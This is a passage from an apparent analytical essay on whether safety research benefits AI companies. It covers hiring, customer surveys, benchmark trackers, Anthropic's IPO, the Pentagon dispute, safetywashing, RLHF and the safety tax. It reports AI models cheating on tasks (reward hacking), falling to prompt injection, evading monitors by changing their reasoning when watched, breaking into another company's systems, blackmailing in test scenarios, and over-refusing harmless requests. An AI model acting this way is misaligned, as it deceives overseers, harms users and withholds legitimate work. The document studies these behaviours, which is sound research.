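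Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or substantial parts of its lead, to act on its mission, so he does not argue that every responsible choice pays. He also admits to a tension, because the strategy works best for the leading company but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects on thezvi that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he thinks this is a bad trade, especially as Amodei accepts that the strategy works to some extent from second place. His objection concerns whether the strategy makes the world safer, and a company could profit from it either way.

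At least one firm has recently copied a competitor's safety commitment. After Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the access falls short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under a White House accord, so government pressure may have mattered as much as Anthropic's example.

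### Recruits

The claim that safety research benefits the firm that does it is most plausible in hiring. Few people can do frontier research, many of them worry about where it leads, and they can choose between employers. A lab they trust gets better applicants or can pay them less. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says this arouses those companies' interest "almost without fail".

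Mowshowitz likes this but doubts that the signal is accurate. He points out in thezvi that somebody who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, and may name a safety practice for that reason. The rejected company then gets an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. That idea is as effective as an accurate one at changing what rivals do, but Anthropic gains nothing from a recruit who would have come anyway.

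Another weakness of Amodei's sample is that he hears from the people who accepted. Candidates who preferred a rival with more computing power, better pay or fewer rules don't get the same request. The practice that attracts a recruit also doesn't have to be research. A recruit might admire a company's governance or its refusal to sell to certain customers, and care little about its interpretability papers.

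Anthropic's share structure hints that its staff care about more than pay. According to thezvi, employees hold a special class of shares that carries votes on certain matters, and the number each person gets depends almost entirely on how much of their ordinary stock they have pledged to charity. A company would have little reason to set up such a scheme if hardly anyone pledged. But employees who pledge stock did not necessarily choose the company for its safety research.

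A company with a reputation for safety can also lose staff if the work disappoints them. The State of AI describes an employee named Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation and resigned the same year. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Coxon is a single case, as is each recruit in Amodei's anecdotes. Better evidence would come from tracking people who had offers from two labs at once, and recording which lab they chose, what each offered to pay, and how long they stayed. Researchers could go further by posting job advertisements that were identical except that half described a lab's safety research, and comparing how many applications each version received.

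### Customers

Amodei has long argued that businesses want to buy safe models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he reasons that companies prefer models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs the same kind of models to avoid disaster. A bank that lets an AI agent move money, for example, has obvious reasons to want one that follows instructions.

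Surveys of business customers give this view some support. Willison (2024) quotes one by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that had invested in Anthropic. Among organizations that moved to a new language model, 46% mentioned security and safety as a motive, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. Security and safety ranked first, but only five points above the last item, and the category includes protection against data leaks. Menlo's findings also give firms a reason to invest in capability research, since it reported that Anthropic's share of the business market had doubled from 12% to 24% as some companies switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available.

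In a survey for a software company (Kong, 2025), 31% of respondents said their most important criterion for choosing a provider was security and compliance with data privacy rules. A provider can meet that criterion with good encryption and the right certificates, without employing any alignment researchers.

People often say in surveys that they care about things they won't pay for. To get around this, Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, gave 1,999 American users of AI assistants six choices each between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The plans in the June 2026 survey differed in price, whether company employees could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou used the choices to calculate what each feature was worth to users.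 They would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to keep employees from reading their conversations.

Ordinary users will therefore pay for a protection that they understand and that benefits them personally. But none of the hypothetical plans offered a model that lied less or was harder to turn into a weapon, so the experiment did not measure what users would pay for the results of safety research. Such a feature would be easy to add to the experiment, but users might well pay less for it, since much of the benefit of a model that refuses to help a terrorist goes to people who don't subscribe.

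Zou also measured trust. Among respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more, and it beat Google's Gemini by 66% to 34%. Yet Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, against 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. The answers of people who know an assistant but do not use it are more informative about reputation:

| Assistant | Non-users who rank it among their three most trusted | Users who do |
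|---|---|---|
| Claude | 41% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 78% |
| Gemini | 60% | not given |

People who have not tried Claude trust it less than its rivals, which suggests that a reputation for safety is not drawing in consumers. Zou concludes that users come to trust Claude by using it. That may be so, but people who already trust a company are also more likely to become its users, and a single survey cannot show which explanation is right. Claude is strong in one area, coding, where it has a third of tasks. But programmers can judge an assistant's work for themselves, and may be choosing Claude because its code runs rather than for its reputation for safety.

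### Whether buyers can see what they are paying for

Askell and colleagues warned that buyers can judge a car's brakes more easily than a neural network. A market can't reward safety that its customers don't see. A third of the business buyers in a survey reported in Fortune (2026) said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. They complained of many options with "similar messaging". Under those conditions, buyers may not be able to tell a developer that has done safety research from one that only advertises it.

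Public test results could help. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026) says the tracker is needed because much of the data from the labs' own safety tests remains private. The benchmarks cover how people could misuse a model, how well its safeguards hold up and how it behaves as an agent working for a user. One measures reward hacking, where an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, for example by passing a check without doing the work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

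TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, so small rates add up. The last column below shows this effect over 20 opportunities, assuming each is independent and as tempting as those in the test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in 20 |
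|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | almost certain |

A business would care about differences this big, since it pays for work that a cheating agent only pretends to do. In this case, customers and safety researchers both want less cheating.

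The ranking depends on the test, however. Prompt injection is an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the AI reads, such as a web page. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two of Google's models resisted it best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Even two tests of cheating can rank models differently. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a cheating rate of 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 39%. No OpenAI model in that ranking did better than 39%, whereas OpenAI models took the top four places in Gray Swan's. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after CheatBench came out, which may explain part of the difference, but buyers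 using different rankings would still choose different suppliers.

Buyers also have to trust the tester. Gray Swan carries out private evaluations for AI labs and developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes models as well as chips. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. There is some evidence that Gray Swan is independent. It pays for its public tests itself, has a published policy on conflicts of interest, and gave one of Nvidia's models the worst score for prompt injection, at 94.3%. It keeps the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents customers from checking the results. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the science and independence of outside testing in general.

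Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a race to the top. Even if it does, customers will reward good behaviour in the finished model, and a developer can also achieve that by using methods others have published. The company that paid for the original research gains something extra only if it applies the results sooner or better than its rivals.

### Investors

A company must publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public, and it is legally liable for the contents. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the prospectus's statement that frontier companies "must invest in safety and alignment". Risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

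Some of those pages support the idea that safety research protects a company's profits. Anthropic warns that its models could become more capable faster than it can make them safe, which could lead to accidents, regulation and a damaged reputation. But it also warns that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping rules for the whole industry. Anthropic's research cannot fully protect its shareholders from that unless its rivals use it too. Anthropic also says in the filing that it might fall behind if it fails "to direct our compute effectively across our workloads", and safety research competes with other research for that compute.

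Anthropic's prospectus expresses less confidence about acting alone than Amodei's essays do. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, reads it as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators but treating the rest of pacing as something that must cover the whole industry. It also says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed in using AI to automate its own research. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Lawyers write prospectuses to include anything that might go wrong, so these warnings are not forecasts. Still, it is telling that the company did not promise investors that safety measures would pay for themselves if its rivals refused to match them.

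Investors did not seem put off. The flotation on November 19 raised $81 billion, the most on record, at $83 a share. The company they bought had been growing extremely fast, as the quarterly revenue in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German analysis of the shares, shows:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 147% |
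| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Over the nine months Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.3 billion, although its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. thezvi notes that by the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A company in that position can hire more safety researchers without dismissing anyone else. Computing power is harder to get because the supply of chips is limited.

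New shareholders can do little about the safety budget, because the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Investors who thought Anthropic spent too much on safety could stay away, but they could not buy a majority and change course. The success of the sale shows that heavy talk of safety, and presumably some spending on it, did not frighten off investors. It does not show whether they paid extra for it. OpenAI, which has a weaker reputation for caution, was seeking money at a valuation of more than $1.2 trillion that autumn, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. The same article reports that Anthropic's existing investors expected that a slower release schedule would not hurt near-term earnings, but the price of their shares depended on others believing this.

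WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45, on November 30, the day Amodei announced a delay to the company's next model. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value and could be read as a reward for caution.

Several other things happened on the same day. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. An analyst estimated that annualized revenue would approach $89 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. There were also reports that Anthropic was about to announce something about the security of encryption. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists the index addition and the revenue estimate as good news for the shares and the delay as bad news. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German analysis, concludes that outsiders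 cannot tell which of the day's events was decisive.

The shares were also swinging sharply before news of the delay. They fell to a low of $73.85 on Wednesday, November 25, and closed on Friday 24% above it. A 16% rise on the Monday is not unusual for a stock this volatile. If the delay did help, investors may have expected it to win favour with regulators, or taken it as a sign that the company felt secure in its lead. The announcement was mostly about timing, so even if it clearly caused the rise, that would be weak evidence of how the market values research.

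### Governments and the Pentagon dispute

If a government makes safety research compulsory, a company that has already done it can comply cheaply while its rivals have to catch up. The company may also have a say in what the rules require. But governments are also customers, and in 2026 Anthropic had a serious dispute with one of the largest.

The quarrel arose from restrictions on the use of Claude, not from how much Anthropic spent on safety research. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a paper on the strategies of AI companies, recounts that in February the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Claude for the military and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. The label allows the government to exclude a company's products from its contracts. Amodei refused because he feared that the military might use the models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

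On March 3 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, carried out the threat under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains why the courts disagreed. In August a district court in California ruled that one of the laws requires a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, does not require one. The government had given evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable to worry that the model might refuse to cooperate when lives depended on it.

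*US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company's intentions might be noble. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not decided by November 20. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expected the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured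 the executive.

Research comes into the dispute indirectly. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and said the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model's design to block military tasks. Developers can build in such restrictions partly because alignment researchers have worked out how to shape a model's behaviour. Most customers value that control because it makes the model reliable, but a customer that wants to decide for itself what the model does may see it as a threat.

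Refusing the Pentagon also seems to have won Anthropic some business. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store while OpenAI was accepting a deal with the military. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on competition in AI markets, reports that visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 288 million in February and 722 million in March. *Pathways to AGI* takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and market may be aligned.

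That reading is plausible for a public stand that anyone can understand and that was in the news for weeks, but few people would download an app because of a paper on interpretability. The visits are also a poor guide to profit, because about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and developers and only 20% from Claude's own site and app. Total revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, so losing defence work did not stop the company's growth, but nobody knows how fast it would have grown without either the contracts or the publicity from the quarrel.

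### What one successful company can show

Anthropic's success is weak evidence that safety research benefits the firm that does it. By late 2026 Anthropic was the developer best known for safety and one of the most valuable companies in the world, and its supporters connect the two. But the Glass.ai count of safety staff covered four frontier developers, and if safety research had no effect on success, the one that invested most would still be the most successful one time in four.

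Other explanations fit the facts at least as well. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* puts Anthropic's share of the market for AI programming tools at 54%, and Claude Code's annualized revenue at $2.5 billion by February 2026. Businesses may have chosen Anthropic for its coding tools and found its safety reputation reassuring, or hardly noticed it. The causation may also run the other way, since a fast-growing company can afford more safety research.

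Mowshowitz, in thezvi, attributes the third-quarter slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth mainly to the models, since customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's reputation for safety had changed much less than the relative quality of its products, yet growth fell, as one would expect if customers care about capability first. OpenAI is also an awkward case for the view that safety research pays. It broke its promise of computing power to the superalignment team and lost the team's leaders in 2024, yet two years later it still had by far the most popular assistant among American consumers.

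Isolating the effect of safety research would require companies with similar models, prices and customers that invested different amounts in it, for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing. There are too few frontier developers for that. It is easier to test one reward at a time, and Gray Swan's tracker could help test whether customers reward safety. When it appeared, some models must have scored better than buyers expected and others worse. If one model from each group were equally capable, cost the same and had been gaining 10% more use each month, their growth afterwards could be compared. If use of the better-scoring model then grew by 12% a month and use of the other by 9%, the three-point gap would be a rough estimate of how much being seen as safe affects monthly growth. Connecting that gain to research would also require knowing how much each developer had spent on it, and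 the companies do not publish those figures.

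## The view that much safety research is product development or publicity

If much safety research is ordinary business labeled as safety, it is even harder to tell what the research earns a company. People who suspect this often conflate two claims. The first is that safety research also improves products, so it costs a company little and would happen anyway. The second is that talk about safety protects established companies from competition. These claims need different evidence, and the first can weaken the second, because research that improves a product is worth paying for even if it does nothing for the company's reputation.

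### How alignment research made chatbots usable

The best example of the first claim is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, which requires a rule that defines a good result. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a robot cleaning a table, and a robot trained on a nearly correct rule may score well without doing what people wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues linked this difficulty to worries about misaligned AI and proposed that people teach the goal by comparing examples of the system's behavior. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Amodei, then at OpenAI.

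In their method, a simulated robot moves about, and a person watches two clips of a second or two and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The researchers adjusted the reward model until its predictions fitted the person's choices, trained a simulated robot to earn a high predicted score, and kept collecting comparisons as the robot improved. After about an hour of human feedback, the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written a rule for one.

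*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to text. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a model to continue a passage in a cheerful or descriptive style. With 60,000, models learned to summarise articles by copying whole sentences from them. Raters liked the summaries, but the researchers suspected that the models were exploiting the raters' reliance on simple rules of thumb.

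OpenAI's alignment team then used the method on GPT-3, which the company was already selling. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks. In one example the team chose, a user asked in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story.

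First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked different answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned their preferences. Finally, GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and training made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to the full GPT-3. The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about, spending more on alignment was a better investment at the time than training a bigger model. Eight months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the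 same methods and slightly different data. ChatGPT was also free and conversational, so its success wasn't due to human feedback alone.

By 2022, a company that cared only about its product would have paid for this research. Such a company would have been less likely to pay for it in 2017, when the results came from simulated robots and Atari games. The safety benefits were patchier than the commercial ones. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, and produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful. But it did no better on two tests of social bias, usually obeyed harmful instructions, and was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible. It improved most at following instructions, which was mostly what customers wanted.

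### Safety scores that rise with capability

If safety and capability overlap, a company can present gains in capability as progress in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this *safetywashing*, the title of their paper, and measured how far safety benchmarks allowed it. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of areas such as mathematics and general knowledge. From these they calculated the single capability score that best captured the differences between the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks.

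Their measure compares two rankings. It is 100% if the models come in the same order on both, 0% if the orders are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the researchers called anything below 40% low. These are some of their results, with each test scored so that higher means safer:

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
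|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as its accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
| TAP | Resisting harmful prompts that another AI keeps refining | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
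| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. They included a leaderboard based on which chatbot answers users prefer and a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers had used such tests in work on alignment and supervision. Few people would call either a safety test today, and leaving them out would lower the share.

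They attributed some safetywashing to public relations, researchers' wish to please grant-makers, and a habit of counting whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. The correlations show how easily a company could mislead people, but they don't measure how often this happens. Their most concrete example was Google DeepMind's use of part of BBQ, a test of social bias. They found that a model's score on that part depended mainly on its capability, and BBQ's creators had never meant that part to measure bias.

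The problem remained two years later, when Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They found that BBQ accuracy was often the only measure of bias in recent commercial model releases, although it correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may reason badly.

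The newer results also show that the overlap varies with the kind of safety. Desai and colleagues found that scores on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour had strong negative correlations with capability, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so this gain in safety would annoy customers. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to behave dangerously as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a popular rating of general ability.

 

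*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that, within one group of models, those with more academic knowledge were better at judging whether a log of an AI agent's actions was unsafe. But the more knowledgeable models behaved worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Samples this small can mislead. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among the first seven models, vanished when the researchers looked at 18.

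Safety also covers several different properties. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used Ren and colleagues' data to identify safety tests that do not track capability. Apart from three tests of jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), many of these tests had little correlation with each other. A company can therefore improve one kind of safety and advertise it while making no progress on the rest.

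All these studies compare finished models, so they show whether a company that pursues capability gets safety as a by-product. They don't test the reverse claim, that safety research improves products. Larger models did not resist jailbreaks better in Ren and colleagues' data, but a bank might still pay for a model that did. A low correlation with capability means that somebody has to work on the problem deliberately, but it doesn't show whether customers will cover the cost.

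### Why the overlap might be good news

*Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, by AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, draws a hopeful conclusion from the same overlap. AE Studio points out that the major labs use human feedback because they could not compete without it, whether or not they care about alignment. It concludes that if more alignment methods make models better, companies will adopt them without laws or appeals to conscience. In the budget model, this is the case where enough overlap removes the conflict between safety and speed.

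AE Studio lists ten recent examples. One is a small model that corrects a larger model's answers, making them more helpful and less harmful. In another, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones, and with about 50,000 training examples these models matched others trained on far more data.

AE Studio chose successes for its list, so the list can't show how often alignment research improves a product. At least four of the ten mainly made models better at mathematics, common-sense questions or planning. Ren and colleagues would want evidence that such methods improve safety more than they improve everything else. Without that evidence, a company that funds them is doing capability research, even if the work has welcome side effects.

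AE Studio accepts that not every alignment method will pay for itself, and asks the government for grants and computing credits to support neglected ideas. That request makes sense only if companies will leave some useful research undone. The overlap between safety research and product development gives companies a reason to fund work whose benefits customers notice, but no reason to fund other safety research, such as work on dangerous behaviour that appears only in future models.

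### Whether safety talk protects incumbents

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

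A better version of the charge doesn't assume that anyone is faking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he writes, but argues that all his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. One would require every developer to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. An executive may find it easier to believe sincerely in such a rule than in one that would hurt the company.

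Karpf is also sceptical of embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects an evaluator who works alongside Anthropic's staff, doing the same work for a fifth of the pay, to apply for a job there eventually. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

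Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute Europe, adds a reason why companies might want protection now. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says OpenAI and Anthropic lack "huge moats", or lasting defences against competitors. Customers can run open-weight models on their own computers at lower cost, and Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that these models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many come from China, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about them. Von Thun thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine, but he doesn't want governments to let the companies form a "safety cartel".

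If this is right, safety research gives a company a competitive advantage by preparing it for rules that it helped to write. Smaller developers and customers who wanted a cheaper model would lose out. This contradicts the view that safety research puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. It also means the research would be profitable for a reason that has little to do with how much harm it prevents.

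The main reply is that some companies have made sacrifices that are hard to explain as publicity. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model instead, which is a bigger sacrifice for a company than publishing an essay. Karpf could answer that Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after selling its shares, when waiting would hurt it least.

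Research that reflects badly on a company's own model is harder to dismiss as product development or publicity. OpenAI reported that the share of bad outcomes in one test of computer use had fallen from 18.8% with an earlier model to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. But it also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor when researchers tested whether the model could evade oversight. Astra had begun to recognise when it was being watched and changed its explanations accordingly. Warning that AI in general is dangerous might help a company that wants strict rules for everyone, but reporting a flaw in its own best model gives customers a reason to buy from a competitor.

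A company might publish such a flaw to make its other statements more believable, but it still has to do real research to find the flaw, so its wish for good publicity has led to something useful. This doesn't address Karpf's point about regulation, because a company can make real sacrifices for safety and still lobby for rules that suit it.

### Two questions to ask about a project

Two questions help to separate these motives: whether the company would fund the project if nobody outside knew about it, and whether it would fund it if it did nothing for the product. A company that cares only about its product would fund the project in the first case but not the second, and the opposite is true of a company that cares only about publicity.

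A company might fund a safety project even if it had to keep the results secret, because they could still improve its product. It might also fund the project even if the results were useless to customers, because publishing them could still bring good publicity. Neither case shows that the company wants to prevent harm. A stricter test is whether it would fund the project without either benefit. Any answer is a guess about what the company would have done, but its past decisions can make some guesses better than others.

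InstructGPT is the easiest case to classify. By 2022 the work was product development, even though an alignment team did it and it grew out of research that was not aimed at a product. OpenAI would surely have funded it even if it could not publish the work, because it gave customers a much better product and added little to the cost of training. If it had not improved the product, OpenAI would have had less reason to hire 40 contractors and train three sizes of model.

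In 2023, OpenAI funded experiments on using a weak model to control a stronger one, even though the work did little for the company's products at the time. People could still judge most of a chatbot's answers for themselves. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have funded the work in secret. It broke even a public promise of computing power to the team behind the experiments, so it might have given still less to a team that nobody had heard of. That is a reason to doubt the company's commitment, but not that of the researchers, some of whom resigned.

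The tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring are the hardest to explain as product development or publicity. They do not make Astra more useful to customers, and some of their results were embarrassing. But OpenAI would probably want the tests even if they were kept secret, because its own models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July and it relies on monitoring to catch the next attempt. A selfish company has good reason to fund research that protects it from its own accidents, but much less reason to fund research on harm that would fall mainly on other people.

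## How much safety work slows or weakens a developer

Safety work gives a company's rivals an edge only if it makes the company's models less capable or more expensive to run, or delays their release. Experiments have measured the first two effects fairly well. The sales lost to delay are harder to estimate, because nobody knows how well a model would have sold if its developer had released it earlier.

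### Loss of ability

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, which Leike calls a performance tax. InstructGPT was an early example in 2022. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later experiments in which models trained on human feedback lost some skill at reading comprehension, translation and question answering. The most effective remedy was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model.

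Newer experiments use reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a refusal. The refusal followed a short, fixed passage of reasoning in one version of the training data (DirectRefusal) and a long passage in the other (SafeChain). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests (AIME24 and MATH500) and a test of PhD-level science (GPQA). The last column gives the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

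| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After it learned to reason | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Learning to reason made the model much better at hard problems and much more willing to give harmful answers. SafeChain halved the harmful answers but removed about a third of the gain in reasoning. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at the reasoning tests than it was before it learned to reason. A safety method can even weaken a model without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on another model, LIMO32B, its science score fell by eight points and its harmful answers rose slightly,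 from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, and the researchers describe their procedure as a simplified version of what companies do. The results are therefore probably closer to a worst case than to what would be seen in a model released by a frontier developer. The source of the training text may help explain the losses, because a third model, DeepSeek32B, lost only one point in science after training on SafeChain, whose text came from a related DeepSeek model.

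*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote safety data to resemble what the target model would have written itself. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% better than after ordinary training on the DirectRefusal dataset, and the model was just as safe. The less the data resembled the model's own writing, the more reasoning ability the model lost. More of the damage therefore seems to come from making a model imitate reasoning unlike its own than from teaching it to refuse.

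Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to stop safety training from working against reasoning at all. At each step of training, they calculated one direction in which to adjust the model's weights for safety, *s*, and another for reasoning, *r*. The two conflict when their inner product *s*·*r* is negative. In that case the method replaces *s* with

*s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) *r*,

which removes the part of the safety adjustment that opposes reasoning. If *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−3, 4), for example, the new safety adjustment is (0, 4). It keeps four fifths of its original length and, for a small enough step, no longer harms reasoning. Sun and colleagues also mixed mathematics, programming and general questions into the training. They averaged the results over several tests:

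| Size of model (billions of weights) | Ability before | Ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

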